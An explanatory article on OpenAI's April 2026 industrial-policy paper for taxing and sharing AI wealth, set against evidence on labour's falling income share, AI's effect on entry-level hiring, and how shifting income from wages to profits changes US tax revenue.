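# Sam Altman's April 2026 Proposals for Taxing and Sharing AI Wealth

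## What OpenAI published in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First*, a 13-page paper of ideas for taxing, sharing and governing the wealth that artificial intelligence (AI) may produce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a blueprint in an interview released that day. The blueprint deals mainly with the United States. Its economic ideas include heavier taxes on profits and investment gains, possible taxes on work that machines take over from people, a national investment fund that could pay every citizen, benefits that expand when AI costs people their jobs, and shorter working hours at full pay.

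The press attributed these proposals to Altman. Allen and VandeHei (2026), in the Axios column *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, presented him as the publisher of a detailed plan for taxing and redistributing the wealth from his own technology. The paper carries no individual's name. OpenAI credited the ideas to its policy and research teams in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the newsletter issue released with the paper.

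OpenAI announced the paper on a web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), where it described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and said they were not "a comprehensive or final set of recommendations". It invited comments by email and promised research grants. The page is now dated 9 June because OpenAI updated it when it stopped taking submissions, after more than 400 responses.

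Eleven of the 20 ideas come under "Building an Open Economy." The other nine come under "Building a Resilient Society," which covers misuse of AI, audits of the most powerful models, dangerous systems that escape control, and limits on how governments use AI.

Both parts start from OpenAI's prediction of a transition to superintelligence, which it defines as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”* quotes this definition from the paper's opening. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted that no such system existed. OpenAI argues that markets usually work well on their own, but that governments have to step in when a technology creates risks and opportunities that existing institutions cannot handle. It stretches the term "industrial policy",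 which normally means government support for chosen industries, to cover much of the tax and welfare system as well.

OpenAI's historical model is the American response to industrialisation. It wrote that the reforms of the Progressive Era in the early 1900s and of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s "helped modernize the social contract" for a world of electricity, combustion engines and mass production. The passage, which Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, credits those reforms with labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education, and ends with the claim that superintelligence will require something "even more ambitious". OpenAI did not include taxes in this list, though the same two periods produced the taxes whose future the blueprint calls into question: the modern federal income tax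 (1913) and the payroll tax that pays for Social Security (1935).

### The economic terms

The tax ideas depend on the distinction between labour income and capital income. Labour income is pay for work, such as wages, salaries and benefits. Capital income comes from owning things, and includes profits, dividends, interest and gains on assets. A tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. Brookings calls wages and salaries the traditional base, and they may shrink dramatically if machines take over a growing range of tasks.

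The payroll tax is the most exposed, because employers and workers pay it only on wages. It funds Social Security and part of Medicare, the health programme for older people. Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and SNAP, the food-assistance programme, draw on general revenue, so lower income tax receipts would hurt them instead. Allen and VandeHei did not make this distinction when they described the danger as a loss of the revenue behind Social Security, Medicaid and SNAP.

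A capital gain is the rise in an asset's value. If someone buys shares for $100 and they rise to $150, the gain is $50. The US generally taxes that gain only when the owner sells, so an owner who never sells can keep getting richer without owing tax on it.

Economists also divide the return on an investment in two. Suppose investors need to expect at least 8% a year to fund a data centre, and it earns 20%. The first 8 points are the normal return, the amount needed to attract the money. The other 12 are an above-normal return, or rent. The usual argument for taxing rent first is that the investment would have gone ahead without it. Clausing (2023), a tax scholar at UCLA, considers the distinction important and finds that the tax system covers both kinds of return, but often imperfectly and incompletely. The blueprint doesn't define OpenAI's phrase "sustained AI-driven returns", which could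 mean rent alone or any lasting profit from AI.

A public wealth fund is an investment fund that a government holds for its citizens. The usual models are Norway's and Alaska's, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists both as worth drawing on. Only Alaska's pays residents directly. A citizen dividend is an equal payment of this kind to every citizen.

### The measures

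The table follows OpenAI's list, with details from The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, which covers the whole paper. A transfer here means a payment from public funds to individuals.

| Measure | What would happen | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | People at the top would pay more tax on their capital gains. | Tax |
| Corporate income | Companies would pay more tax on their profits. | Tax |
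| AI-driven returns | The government would aim some further measure at lasting profits from AI. | Tax, form left open |
| Automated labour | The government would look into taxes connected with work that machines or software do. | Tax, to be explored |
| Wage-linked incentives | Firms that keep and retrain their workers would get a financial reward. | Depends on employers |
| Public wealth fund | A national fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. | Transfer |
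| Adaptive safety nets | Unemployment benefits, cash aid, wage insurance and training vouchers would expand when AI displaces enough workers, then shrink again. | Transfer |
| Family benefit | People who look after others would get direct support. | Transfer |
| Efficiency dividends | Employers would pass on savings from AI as shorter hours, better benefits or higher pay. | Depends on employers |
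| Portable benefits | Health cover, pensions and training would follow workers from job to job. | Depends partly on employers |
| Worker voice | Employees would have a formal say in how their workplace uses AI. | Depends on employers |

Wage insurance, in the seventh row, makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less. The other proposals in the first part are help for workers who start AI-based businesses, cheap access to AI for everyone, faster expansion of the electricity grid, and AI-equipped laboratories across the country.

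OpenAI did not connect the taxes in the table to the citizen dividend. In its newsletter, OpenAI says the tax changes are meant to "sustain public programs as labor income evolves", which means keeping existing commitments such as Social Security solvent. As The Decoder points out, the paper leaves open how the fund would be financed. A tax on automation therefore might not pay for the dividend, and the dividend might have no money behind it even if Congress passed every tax on the list.

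### How firm the proposals are

OpenAI's 13-page blueprint gives no tax rate, no size for the fund and no timetable, so Allen and VandeHei were generous to call it "detailed". The verbs it uses for its proposals vary a good deal.

The core of the tax programme is one sentence, which Angelo (2026) printed in full in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. In it, OpenAI suggests that policymakers "could rebalance the tax base" by relying more on revenue from capital, and its examples are capital gains at the top, corporate income, or targeted measures on AI-driven returns. Because the examples are joined by "or", Congress could follow the suggestion by raising the corporate rate alone. OpenAI is more tentative about automated labour, which comes last, and speaks only of "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor".

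Several headlines presented this as a demand, including The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) and City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. City AM also counted the automation tax among the measures on AI-driven returns, though OpenAI's sentence lists the two separately. A firm with no profit would owe nothing under a tax on returns, but it could still owe a tax on automated labour for replacing staff with software. The phrase "robot tax" also came from the press. Allen and VandeHei used it as a label for the idea, but they wrote more accurately that the document "floats" such taxes.

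Like the press, OpenAI's newsletter used firmer language than the paper. It rewrote each of the 20 ideas as an instruction, so that "could rebalance" became "Shift tax systems toward capital and AI-driven gains". The newsletter's summary omitted the idea about automated labour that had made the headlines.

Some coverage of the wealth fund is more specific than OpenAI's text about where the money would come from. In the passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI leaves governments and the AI industry to work out together "how to best seed the Fund". Allen and VandeHei write that AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, which is a reasonable guess about where such talks might lead, but the passage doesn't commit anyone to it. Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares; that figure is not in the blueprint. OpenAI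 doesn't commit to paying citizens either, writing only that the returns "could be distributed directly" to them.

Under the safety-net proposal, governments would track unemployment and signs of displacement by region and industry. Extra help would start once the figures passed "pre-defined thresholds" (quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*), but the proposal doesn't specify those thresholds. According to Quartz, the advantage is that support could grow without new legislation each time. The scheme would still need a first law, and its cost depends on where the thresholds are set.

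OpenAI is most specific about working hours. It proposes that governments give employers and unions an incentive to run time-limited pilots of a 32-hour or four-day week "with no loss in pay", according to the text that NDTV quotes. The pilots would have to hold output and service levels constant. If they succeeded, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both. The proposal doesn't say what the incentive would be or who would pay for it.

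The method OpenAI recommends partly explains this unevenness. It wants organizations outside government to try new approaches first and measure the results, and governments to then expand the ones that worked. A shorter work week suits this method well, but a capital gains tax doesn't, because no company or charity can run a trial of one.

### What Altman told Axios

Altman gave Axios a long recorded interview, *OpenAI’s warning*, to go with the release. When Axios co-founder Mike Allen opened by calling the paper "a very ambitious new agenda", Altman replied, "I think an agenda is too strong of a word." He said the paper offered ideas, some of which would turn out to be bad. He also said OpenAI might be wrong about the timing, because society could take much longer to adapt than the company expects even if the technology arrives on schedule.

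Allen then asked which idea was most doable and which was the moonshot. Altman gave a rough ranking. He saw the most political energy behind building power supply to hold down electricity prices, and he thought something would happen on privacy. He considered audits of advanced AI systems harder. Large changes to the tax system or the economy came last, and he placed them "in the Overton window, but near the edges". The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, so Altman was claiming only that the tax ideas could be discussed, not that they could pass. He said the gap in defences against cyberattacks was the one to close this year, while the economic ideas could wait somewhat longer. In the 22 minutes that Axios released, he did not name any specific tax or bring up the wealth fund or the four-day week.

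His caution fits the proposals' poor political prospects. Allen told him that an Axios editor thought the paper read like a "Bernie Sanders fever dream", referring to the left-wing senator from Vermont. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* reported that many of the ideas had circulated in Washington for years, mostly among progressives, and that most were unlikely to become law under President Trump. Fortune (2026) reported on the day the paper came out that other readers doubted the company's motives.

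Altman said he had talked to both parties and found more openness than he expected. His example was a senior Republican, whom he would not name, who believed firmly in free markets and disliked giving such ideas any attention. Altman said this person had nonetheless concluded that capitalism depends on some balance between labour and capital, and that AI could leave "way too much leverage" with capital. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of Republican support, but the premise of the tax proposals is clearer in it than in the blueprint. If income does not move from workers to owners, most of the reason for moving taxes from wages to capital disappears.

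## Is AI shifting income from workers to owners?

InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* quotes the forecast behind the blueprint's tax ideas. OpenAI writes that AI may change the economy by "expanding corporate profits and capital gains while potentially reducing reliance on labor income", which could leave the main social programmes short of money. Six months earlier, the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, had written in the foreword to OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025) that AI was so far "more enabler than replacer". The two statements are compatible because the first is about the future, but OpenAI was proposing a remedy for a shift that its own economist had seen only early signs of.

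### From automated tasks to lost revenue

The forecast has four steps: AI takes over tasks that people now do, firms need fewer paid hours for each unit of output, profits and share values grow faster than wages, and programmes that depend on wage taxes lose revenue. Each step can happen without the next.

Suppose a firm sells a service for $100, of which $60 goes to wages and $40 to everything else, including the owners' return. If AI then does a third of the work at almost no cost, wages fall to $40 per sale. Whether the owners keep the $20 saved depends on several things.

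The saving may never appear, because most jobs combine many tasks. Software that drafts a contract in a minute saves little if a lawyer must spend an hour checking it. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites a 2025 study by the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, which estimated that about a quarter of the world's workers have jobs at least partly exposed to generative AI. The agency thought these jobs were more likely to change than to disappear. Exposure here means that AI could do some of the tasks, whether or not employers use it for them.

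A real saving can also increase sales if the firm cuts its price. If sales rise by half, wages of $40 per sale bring the wage bill back to $60 for each original sale. Workers the firm no longer needs can also move into new kinds of work. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They still expect about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) to have to leave declining occupations, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Even if the number of jobs rises, labour's share of income can fall if pay grows more slowly than profits.

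Who gains from AI also depends heavily on competition. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported a November speech on this by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He said that if AI companies keep competing, the technology could become cheap and available to everyone, as the internet did, but if a handful of companies win, the gains go increasingly to their owners. In the example, rivals with the same AI might force the firm's price down to $80, leaving the owners no better off and each customer $20 richer. Labour's share of the firm's revenue would still fall from 60% to 50%, because wages would now be $40 out of $80. Competition therefore protects people more reliably as customers than as workers, although customers will spend their $20 on other things that people have to make.

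*The future of tax policy* (2026), by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, takes the displacement argument further than OpenAI does. It describes a first stage in which AI raises productivity and gradually displaces workers, while people still consume most of the output. In a later, hypothetical stage, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources to build data centres and power plants, and companies run by AI reinvest most of their surplus. Taxes on wages would then raise little money. Taxes on profits would also raise little, because the companies would report so little profit. The blueprint's plan to rely more on taxing capital would bring in much less than in the first stage. Korinek has an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

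### Labour's falling share

Income has been moving from workers to owners. In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, including by employees, companies and landlords. This year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth roughly $330 billion a year.

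The ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of what owners gain. Government statisticians don't count a self-employed person's earnings as employee compensation, so the ratio falls when more people work for themselves. The total also includes depreciation, the income that companies need to replace worn-out equipment. Chips and software lose value fast, so a country that builds many data centres will show a lower labour share even if owners keep no more income after replacing them.

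The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) includes an estimate for the work of the self-employed but does not account for depreciation. It covers businesses outside farming and leaves out government. On that measure, labour's share was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two official measures differ in level because they cover different parts of the economy, but both are at record lows.

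The decline in workers' share of income began about two decades before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Barr said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the change to automation, globalisation and weaker unions. The last two need not involve AI.

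Labour's share has fallen faster this year, however. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts it at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, an average loss of about 0.4 points a year. The share then fell a full point in the next two quarters, roughly five times that rate. Two quarters is a short period, and the bureau often revises its numbers, so the faster decline could be noise.

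Labour's share of income falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces, even if real pay rises. In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose 4.2%, or 0.7% after consumer price inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

The split was sharper among companies outside finance. Their labour cost per unit of output fell 0.8% over the year and their profit per unit rose 18.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is the pattern OpenAI predicted, but it could have causes other than AI replacing workers. Companies may have raised prices faster than their costs rose. Some of the profit may also come from the AI boom itself, through sales of chips, servers and cloud capacity to firms building data centres. Those profits would increase capital income without any worker losing a job to software, and they could shrink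 when construction slows.

### Productivity

If employers were already replacing people on a large scale, output per remaining hour of work should have risen sharply. The bureau measures this by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked, including by the self-employed. It estimates that output per hour grew 2.4% over the past year, revised up from 2.1%, which is respectable but not extraordinary. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

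In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, with output growing at the same rate and hours flat. The bureau's preliminary estimate had been 3.6%, and a revision that large makes a single quarter poor evidence in either direction. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so the improvement came from outside manufacturing, which is where office software would have its effect. The same numbers would also result if firms had stopped hiring and asked more of their existing staff, or if new equipment unrelated to AI had made work faster.

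Total hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2% over the year. Employers are getting more output from about the same amount of labour, and so far the economy has grown enough to keep hours from falling.

### Hiring, layoffs and unemployment

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two groups found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. They extended the trend from 2005 to 2019 to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. They concluded that the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

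The size of such a gap depends on the trend line used to measure it. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession and a long recovery, so starting the trend in a different year would give a different number. An ageing population also slows job growth regardless of technology. The two groups themselves name higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. RAISE US also has some stake in the subject. Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says that about two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US's work on training people for the AI economy.

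The same report also shows, without relying on a trend line, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The weakness is concentrated in office work, where AI is most useful. But the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies used AI in daily operations, so something else must have started it. Job postings give more direct evidence of an effect from AI, though a modest one. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

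Layoff figures suggest that AI has not caused a large shock to employment so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported this December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, and others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash. The count also excludes jobs that companies left unfilled after workers departed. Goldman also estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so AI investment has been creating work for builders while AI software may be reducing it for office staff.

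Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to official figures reported by HRD America. The rate comes from a monthly household survey that counts people as unemployed only if they have no job and have recently looked for one. It therefore leaves out a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café, and one who has gone back to university and stopped looking for work. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the unemployment rate will show the effect late, and any benefit that starts when unemployment rises will be late too. Retirement and lower immigration can also keep the rate down while employers hire very little, because they slow growth in the number of people seeking work.

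Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI". In remarks quoted by IANS in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026), he added that AI was making some workers more productive, raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations. He also saw signs that it was replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors.

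### Studies of exposed occupations

National totals reflect AI along with everything else that affects the economy, so economists have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations in which it can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, is the study that drew the most attention. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They grouped the workers by age and by how exposed their occupation was to AI, and tracked employment from before ChatGPT's release. In the first version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew.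 The economists' explanation was that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) discusses the study and the objections to it.

The obvious rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, in 2021 and 2022, then cut back when interest rates rose. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so these cuts could look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, so that a firm cutting all its staff equally would not affect the result. This method cannot rule out that firms had hired too many junior programmers in particular. An August 2026 update still found young workers in exposed occupations doing clearly worse than their peers in other occupations, according to DoNews' *AI正在打断职场的“晋升天梯”*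 (2026), a Chinese business column.

*AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) describes separate research on people starting new jobs. Entry into the most exposed occupations by workers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by about 14% since 2022, yet unemployment in those occupations had not visibly risen. This agrees with the Stanford result and with the account of missing hires from Burning Glass and RAISE US. But the strongest evidence covers only 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, who earn a small part of national wages, so even a large drop in their employment could explain very little of labour's falling share.

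Evidence from Denmark points the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Many used chatbots and reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. Their earnings and hours had not changed, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. This design is stronger than a trend line because it records who used the tools. But the data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long pieces of work alone, and Danish employers and unions may share gains differently from American ones.

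Anthropic is an early example of heavy use of such agents. According to DoNews, the company reported in October that entry-level recruits had fallen from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires within a year. By August, its employees' AI agents ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Anthropic was growing fast during this time, so it was changing whom it hired without shrinking. It is also one of the most AI-intensive employers, and most firms may take years to follow it, or may never do so.

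### How much of this is AI

People who think the shift has begun can cite the record-low labour share, the jump in unit profits and weak junior hiring in the occupations where AI is strongest. If companies adjust by not hiring, the effects will build up slowly and then look sudden, because the juniors not hired each year will later be missing from the mid-career workforce. B&FT's *AI and the broken career ladder* (2026) argues that AI can disrupt particular tasks and firms early even while its effects on the whole economy are limited, and that governments that wait for clear proof will act too late.

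Sceptics can point out that labour's share of income stayed within the same five-point band for half a century while tractors, assembly lines and computers replaced whole categories of work. New tasks and higher demand created other jobs for the displaced workers. Adoption was also slow, and Chatterji wrote in 2025 that electricity and the internet had existed for decades before people realised their full potential. This record became less reassuring after 2001, when the share fell below its old range and did not return, and AI is improving faster than those technologies did. Still, the sceptics are right that the decline began long before ChatGPT.

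Income is shifting from workers to owners, and AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has shown that AI caused more than a small part of the overall shift. Taxes on wages raise less revenue if wages fall behind the rest of the economy, whether because of AI, trade, weak unions or anything else. The cause matters more for taxes aimed specifically at AI or automation, since these would miss a shift that came mostly from something else.

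### Whether the government would lose money

The last step in OpenAI's argument, that lower wages would leave programmes underfunded, looks sound at first because most federal tax revenue comes from labour. Korinek and Lockwood estimate labour's share at about three quarters. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%, and only about a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income.

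But income that shifts from workers to owners is still taxed, and an economy with powerful AI would be larger. The economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner modelled several combinations of growth, job loss and inequality. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* reports that AI improved the federal budget in every scenario. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes Congress's official forecasts, expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP now to 175% in 2056. In the scenarios, AI lowered the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, so even the best case left debt near 126% of GDP.

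The scenario that was best for the debt was also the worst for workers, with AI costing people their jobs and the gains going to those at the top. This contradicts the simplest version of OpenAI's warning, in which a shift from wages to profits leaves the government with less money. But Social Security relies on the payroll tax, so it could still run short even if the Treasury as a whole did better. Congress would then have to move money into it from other taxes. Gordon and Patel add that even in the scenario with the largest shift to capital, the tax system captured only a fraction of the new income, because the US taxes capital income lightly. Taxing the same gains at ordinary income tax rates would have brought the debt below its present share of GDP.

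## Raising taxes on profits and capital gains

The federal government takes most of its revenue from individuals and little from companies. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) puts receipts for the ten months to July 2026 at $4,485 billion. Individual income taxes supplied 53% of this, and social insurance contributions, mostly payroll taxes, supplied 34%. Corporate income tax supplied 6.5% ($293 billion), customs duties 3.4%, and excise duties, estate taxes and smaller items the last 3%.

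Corporate tax receipts have been falling while profits rise. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Monthly Budget Review for January 2026* (2026) reported that receipts from October to January were 16% lower than a year before, and pointed to the larger deductions for investment in the 2025 tax law. By the end of May the drop had reached 30%, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026). Part of this is timing, because a company that deducts the full cost of its servers this year has nothing left to deduct for them next year. But if companies buy more servers every year, the deductions on new servers will more than replace the ones already used up. A boom in data centres can therefore raise profits and lower corporate tax revenue at the same time.

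The U.S. government would also be introducing any new tax on capital while running a large deficit that has little to do with AI. The deficit was $1.99 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the largest in five years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

### What happens to $100

Suppose an employer spends another $100 on a worker in the 22% income tax bracket, which for a single person starts at about $50,000 of taxable income. The employer and worker each pay payroll tax of 7.65% of the wage. The employer's share comes out of the $100 first, leaving a wage of $92.89. Payroll and income taxes together take about $35 of the $100.

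Now suppose software replaces the worker at almost no cost and the $100 becomes profit. The company no longer has a wage to deduct, so it pays 21% corporate tax and has $79 left. Whether the government collects anything more depends on what the company does with the $79 and who owns its shares.

The table uses the top rates in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), which are 37% on wages, 20% on capital gains and 21% on company profits. Most dividends are taxed at the same rates as capital gains, and high-income investors pay a further 3.8%. The table excludes state taxes.

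| What becomes of the $100 | Payroll tax | Corporate tax | Personal income tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a worker in the 22% bracket | $14.20 | – | $20.40 | $34.60 |
| Wage of a worker in the 37% bracket | $3.70 | – | $36.50 | $40.20 |
| Profit, paid as a dividend to a top-rate shareholder | – | $21.00 | $18.80 | $39.80 |
| Profit, paid as a dividend to a shareholder who owes 15% | – | $21.00 | $11.90 | $32.90 |
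| Profit, kept in the company while shareholders hold on to their shares | – | $21.00 | – | $21.00 |
| Profit, paid as a dividend to a tax-exempt owner such as a university endowment | – | $21.00 | – | $21.00 |
| No taxable profit, because of losses or deductions | – | – | – | $0.00 |

A shift from wages to profits can raise or lower tax revenue. The government gains about $5 if the money moves from a middle earner to a rich shareholder as a dividend. It loses about $14 if the company keeps the profit and nobody sells shares, and it loses all the tax on that money if the company has enough deductions to report no profit. The amount of tax lost through retained profits and deductions therefore matters more than the gap between the headline rates of 37% on wages and 21% on profits.

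Social Security and Medicare lose revenue in every case, because profits are not subject to payroll tax. Workers who earn less also build up smaller Social Security pensions, which saves the program money, but only decades after the revenue is lost.

Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* makes the contrast look starker by comparing an average tax burden on labour of 34.9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with an average corporate rate of 20.2%. Windfall Trust, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, notes that shareholders may also owe tax on the same profits, but considers this tax easy to defer or avoid. For rich Americans who take dividends, the shareholder tax closes most of the gap.

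The employer may also not keep all of the $100 as profit. If it pays $40 to an AI developer that is losing money, the employer owes 21% tax on the remaining $60, or $12.60, and the developer owes no tax on the $40.

### Capital gains at the top

OpenAI suggests higher taxes on "capital gains at the top" without saying where the top begins. The simplest version would raise the 20% rate for people with the highest incomes. The government would not need a new system to collect the tax, since brokers already report share sales to the tax authorities and investors list their gains on their annual returns.

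The tax is easy to postpone, however, because the investor chooses when to sell. Suppose she buys $100 of shares that grow 8% a year for 30 years. She would end up with $590 if she paid 23.8% tax on the gain every year, or $791 if she paid only when she sold at the end. If she dies without selling, her heirs receive shares worth $1,006 and nobody pays income tax on the gain, because US law resets the purchase price to the value on the day of death. While she holds the shares, she can borrow against them to fund her spending. The largest estates may owe estate tax, but estate and gift taxes together brought in less than 1% of federal receipts.

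If Congress raised the tax on dividends and share sales, rich people would take more of their income as unsold gains, which Brookings, in an overview of business tax proposals, calls an "escape hatch" from most other attempts to tax investors. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its early investors have enormous gains on paper, and a tax on sales will not reach those gains until they sell.

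Many shareholders would owe no capital gains tax, however high the rate. Foreigners held more than 40% of US company stock in 2022 and generally owe no US tax on their gains. Nonprofits and retirement accounts hold another large share.

Congress could close this loophole by taxing gains every year, whether or not the owner sells. President Biden proposed a minimum tax of 25% on total income, including unsold gains, for people worth more than $100 million. Brookings raises several difficulties with such plans. Tax officials would have to value private companies and other assets that have no market price. The Supreme Court might strike down a wealth tax, and possibly a tax on unsold gains, although legal scholars have made strong arguments that the latter is constitutional. Biden's tax would also have applied to about the richest 0.01% of households, who held roughly 7% of the country's wealth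 in 2016, so the owners of the other 93% would have paid nothing extra.

Taxing gains when the owner dies would be simpler. The investor in the example could still defer her tax for 30 years, but her family could no longer avoid it. A higher rate on sales would then also raise more revenue, since people would have less reason to hold shares until death.

### Khosla's plan

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, proposed a more specific version in March (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). The government would tax capital gains at the same rates as wages and use the money to end federal income tax for everyone who earns less than $100,000, which is more than 100 million people.

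The only figure Khosla offers for the cost is that people who earn more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes. This shows who pays the tax now, but not how much more a higher rate would raise or how much the exemption would cost. If the exempted people paid a tenth of all individual income tax, for example, exempting them would have cost about $240 billion in the ten months the Treasury figures cover.

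The other half of the sum, from capital gains, depends on how investors react. The top rate on gains would rise from 23.8% to 40.8%, including the 3.8% surtax. Revenue from top-rate investors would rise only if their taxable sales fell by less than about 42%, since the higher rate on the remaining 58% would raise about as much as the current rate does on all of them. That would be a very large fall, but rich shareholders can often wait to sell, and the plan as Lichtenberg describes it doesn't change the rule on inherited shares. Changing that rule would make an increase in revenue considerably more likely.

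The exemption also needs a rule for incomes above $100,000. If it ended at that point, someone whose pay rose from $99,000 to $101,000 would owe tax on the whole amount and end up poorer. Exempting everyone's first $100,000 would avoid this, but it would cost much more because people with high incomes would get the tax cut too.

The plan also would not change the payroll tax. A worker in the 12% bracket pays $11.10 in income tax on the $100 in the earlier example, but the payroll tax is $14.20. Khosla would eliminate the smaller tax and leave Social Security as dependent on wages as it is now. He would also make the rest of the budget depend more on capital gains, which collapse when share prices do.

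The headline on Lichtenberg's article attributes the exemption to Altman as well. OpenAI's tax passage, as Angelo printed it, contains no tax cut for workers.

### Corporate income

A tax on corporate profits avoids several of these problems because the company pays it before the money reaches any shareholder. The tax is due whether the shareholder sells, dies, lives abroad or is a pension fund. It applies to revenue minus costs such as wages, materials, interest and equipment, and the system for collecting it already exists.

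Corporate tax revenue has nonetheless been falling for decades relative to GDP and profits. Brookings reports that it averaged 2.6% of GDP in the 1970s and cites a CBO projection of 1.3% for the coming decade. Companies that owe the tax paid more than 25% of their economic profits in the late 1970s, but only about 13% between 2018 and 2022. Congress cut the rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. Many firms had also reorganised as partnerships and similar businesses, where the owners pay personal income tax on the profits and the firm pays none.

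Multinational companies can also report profits in countries with low taxes. This is easiest when the valuable asset is software or a patent, because a subsidiary abroad can own it and charge the American company for its use. Clausing estimated that this cost the US more than $100 billion a year by 2017. An AI model is this kind of asset, although the data centres that run it are harder to move.

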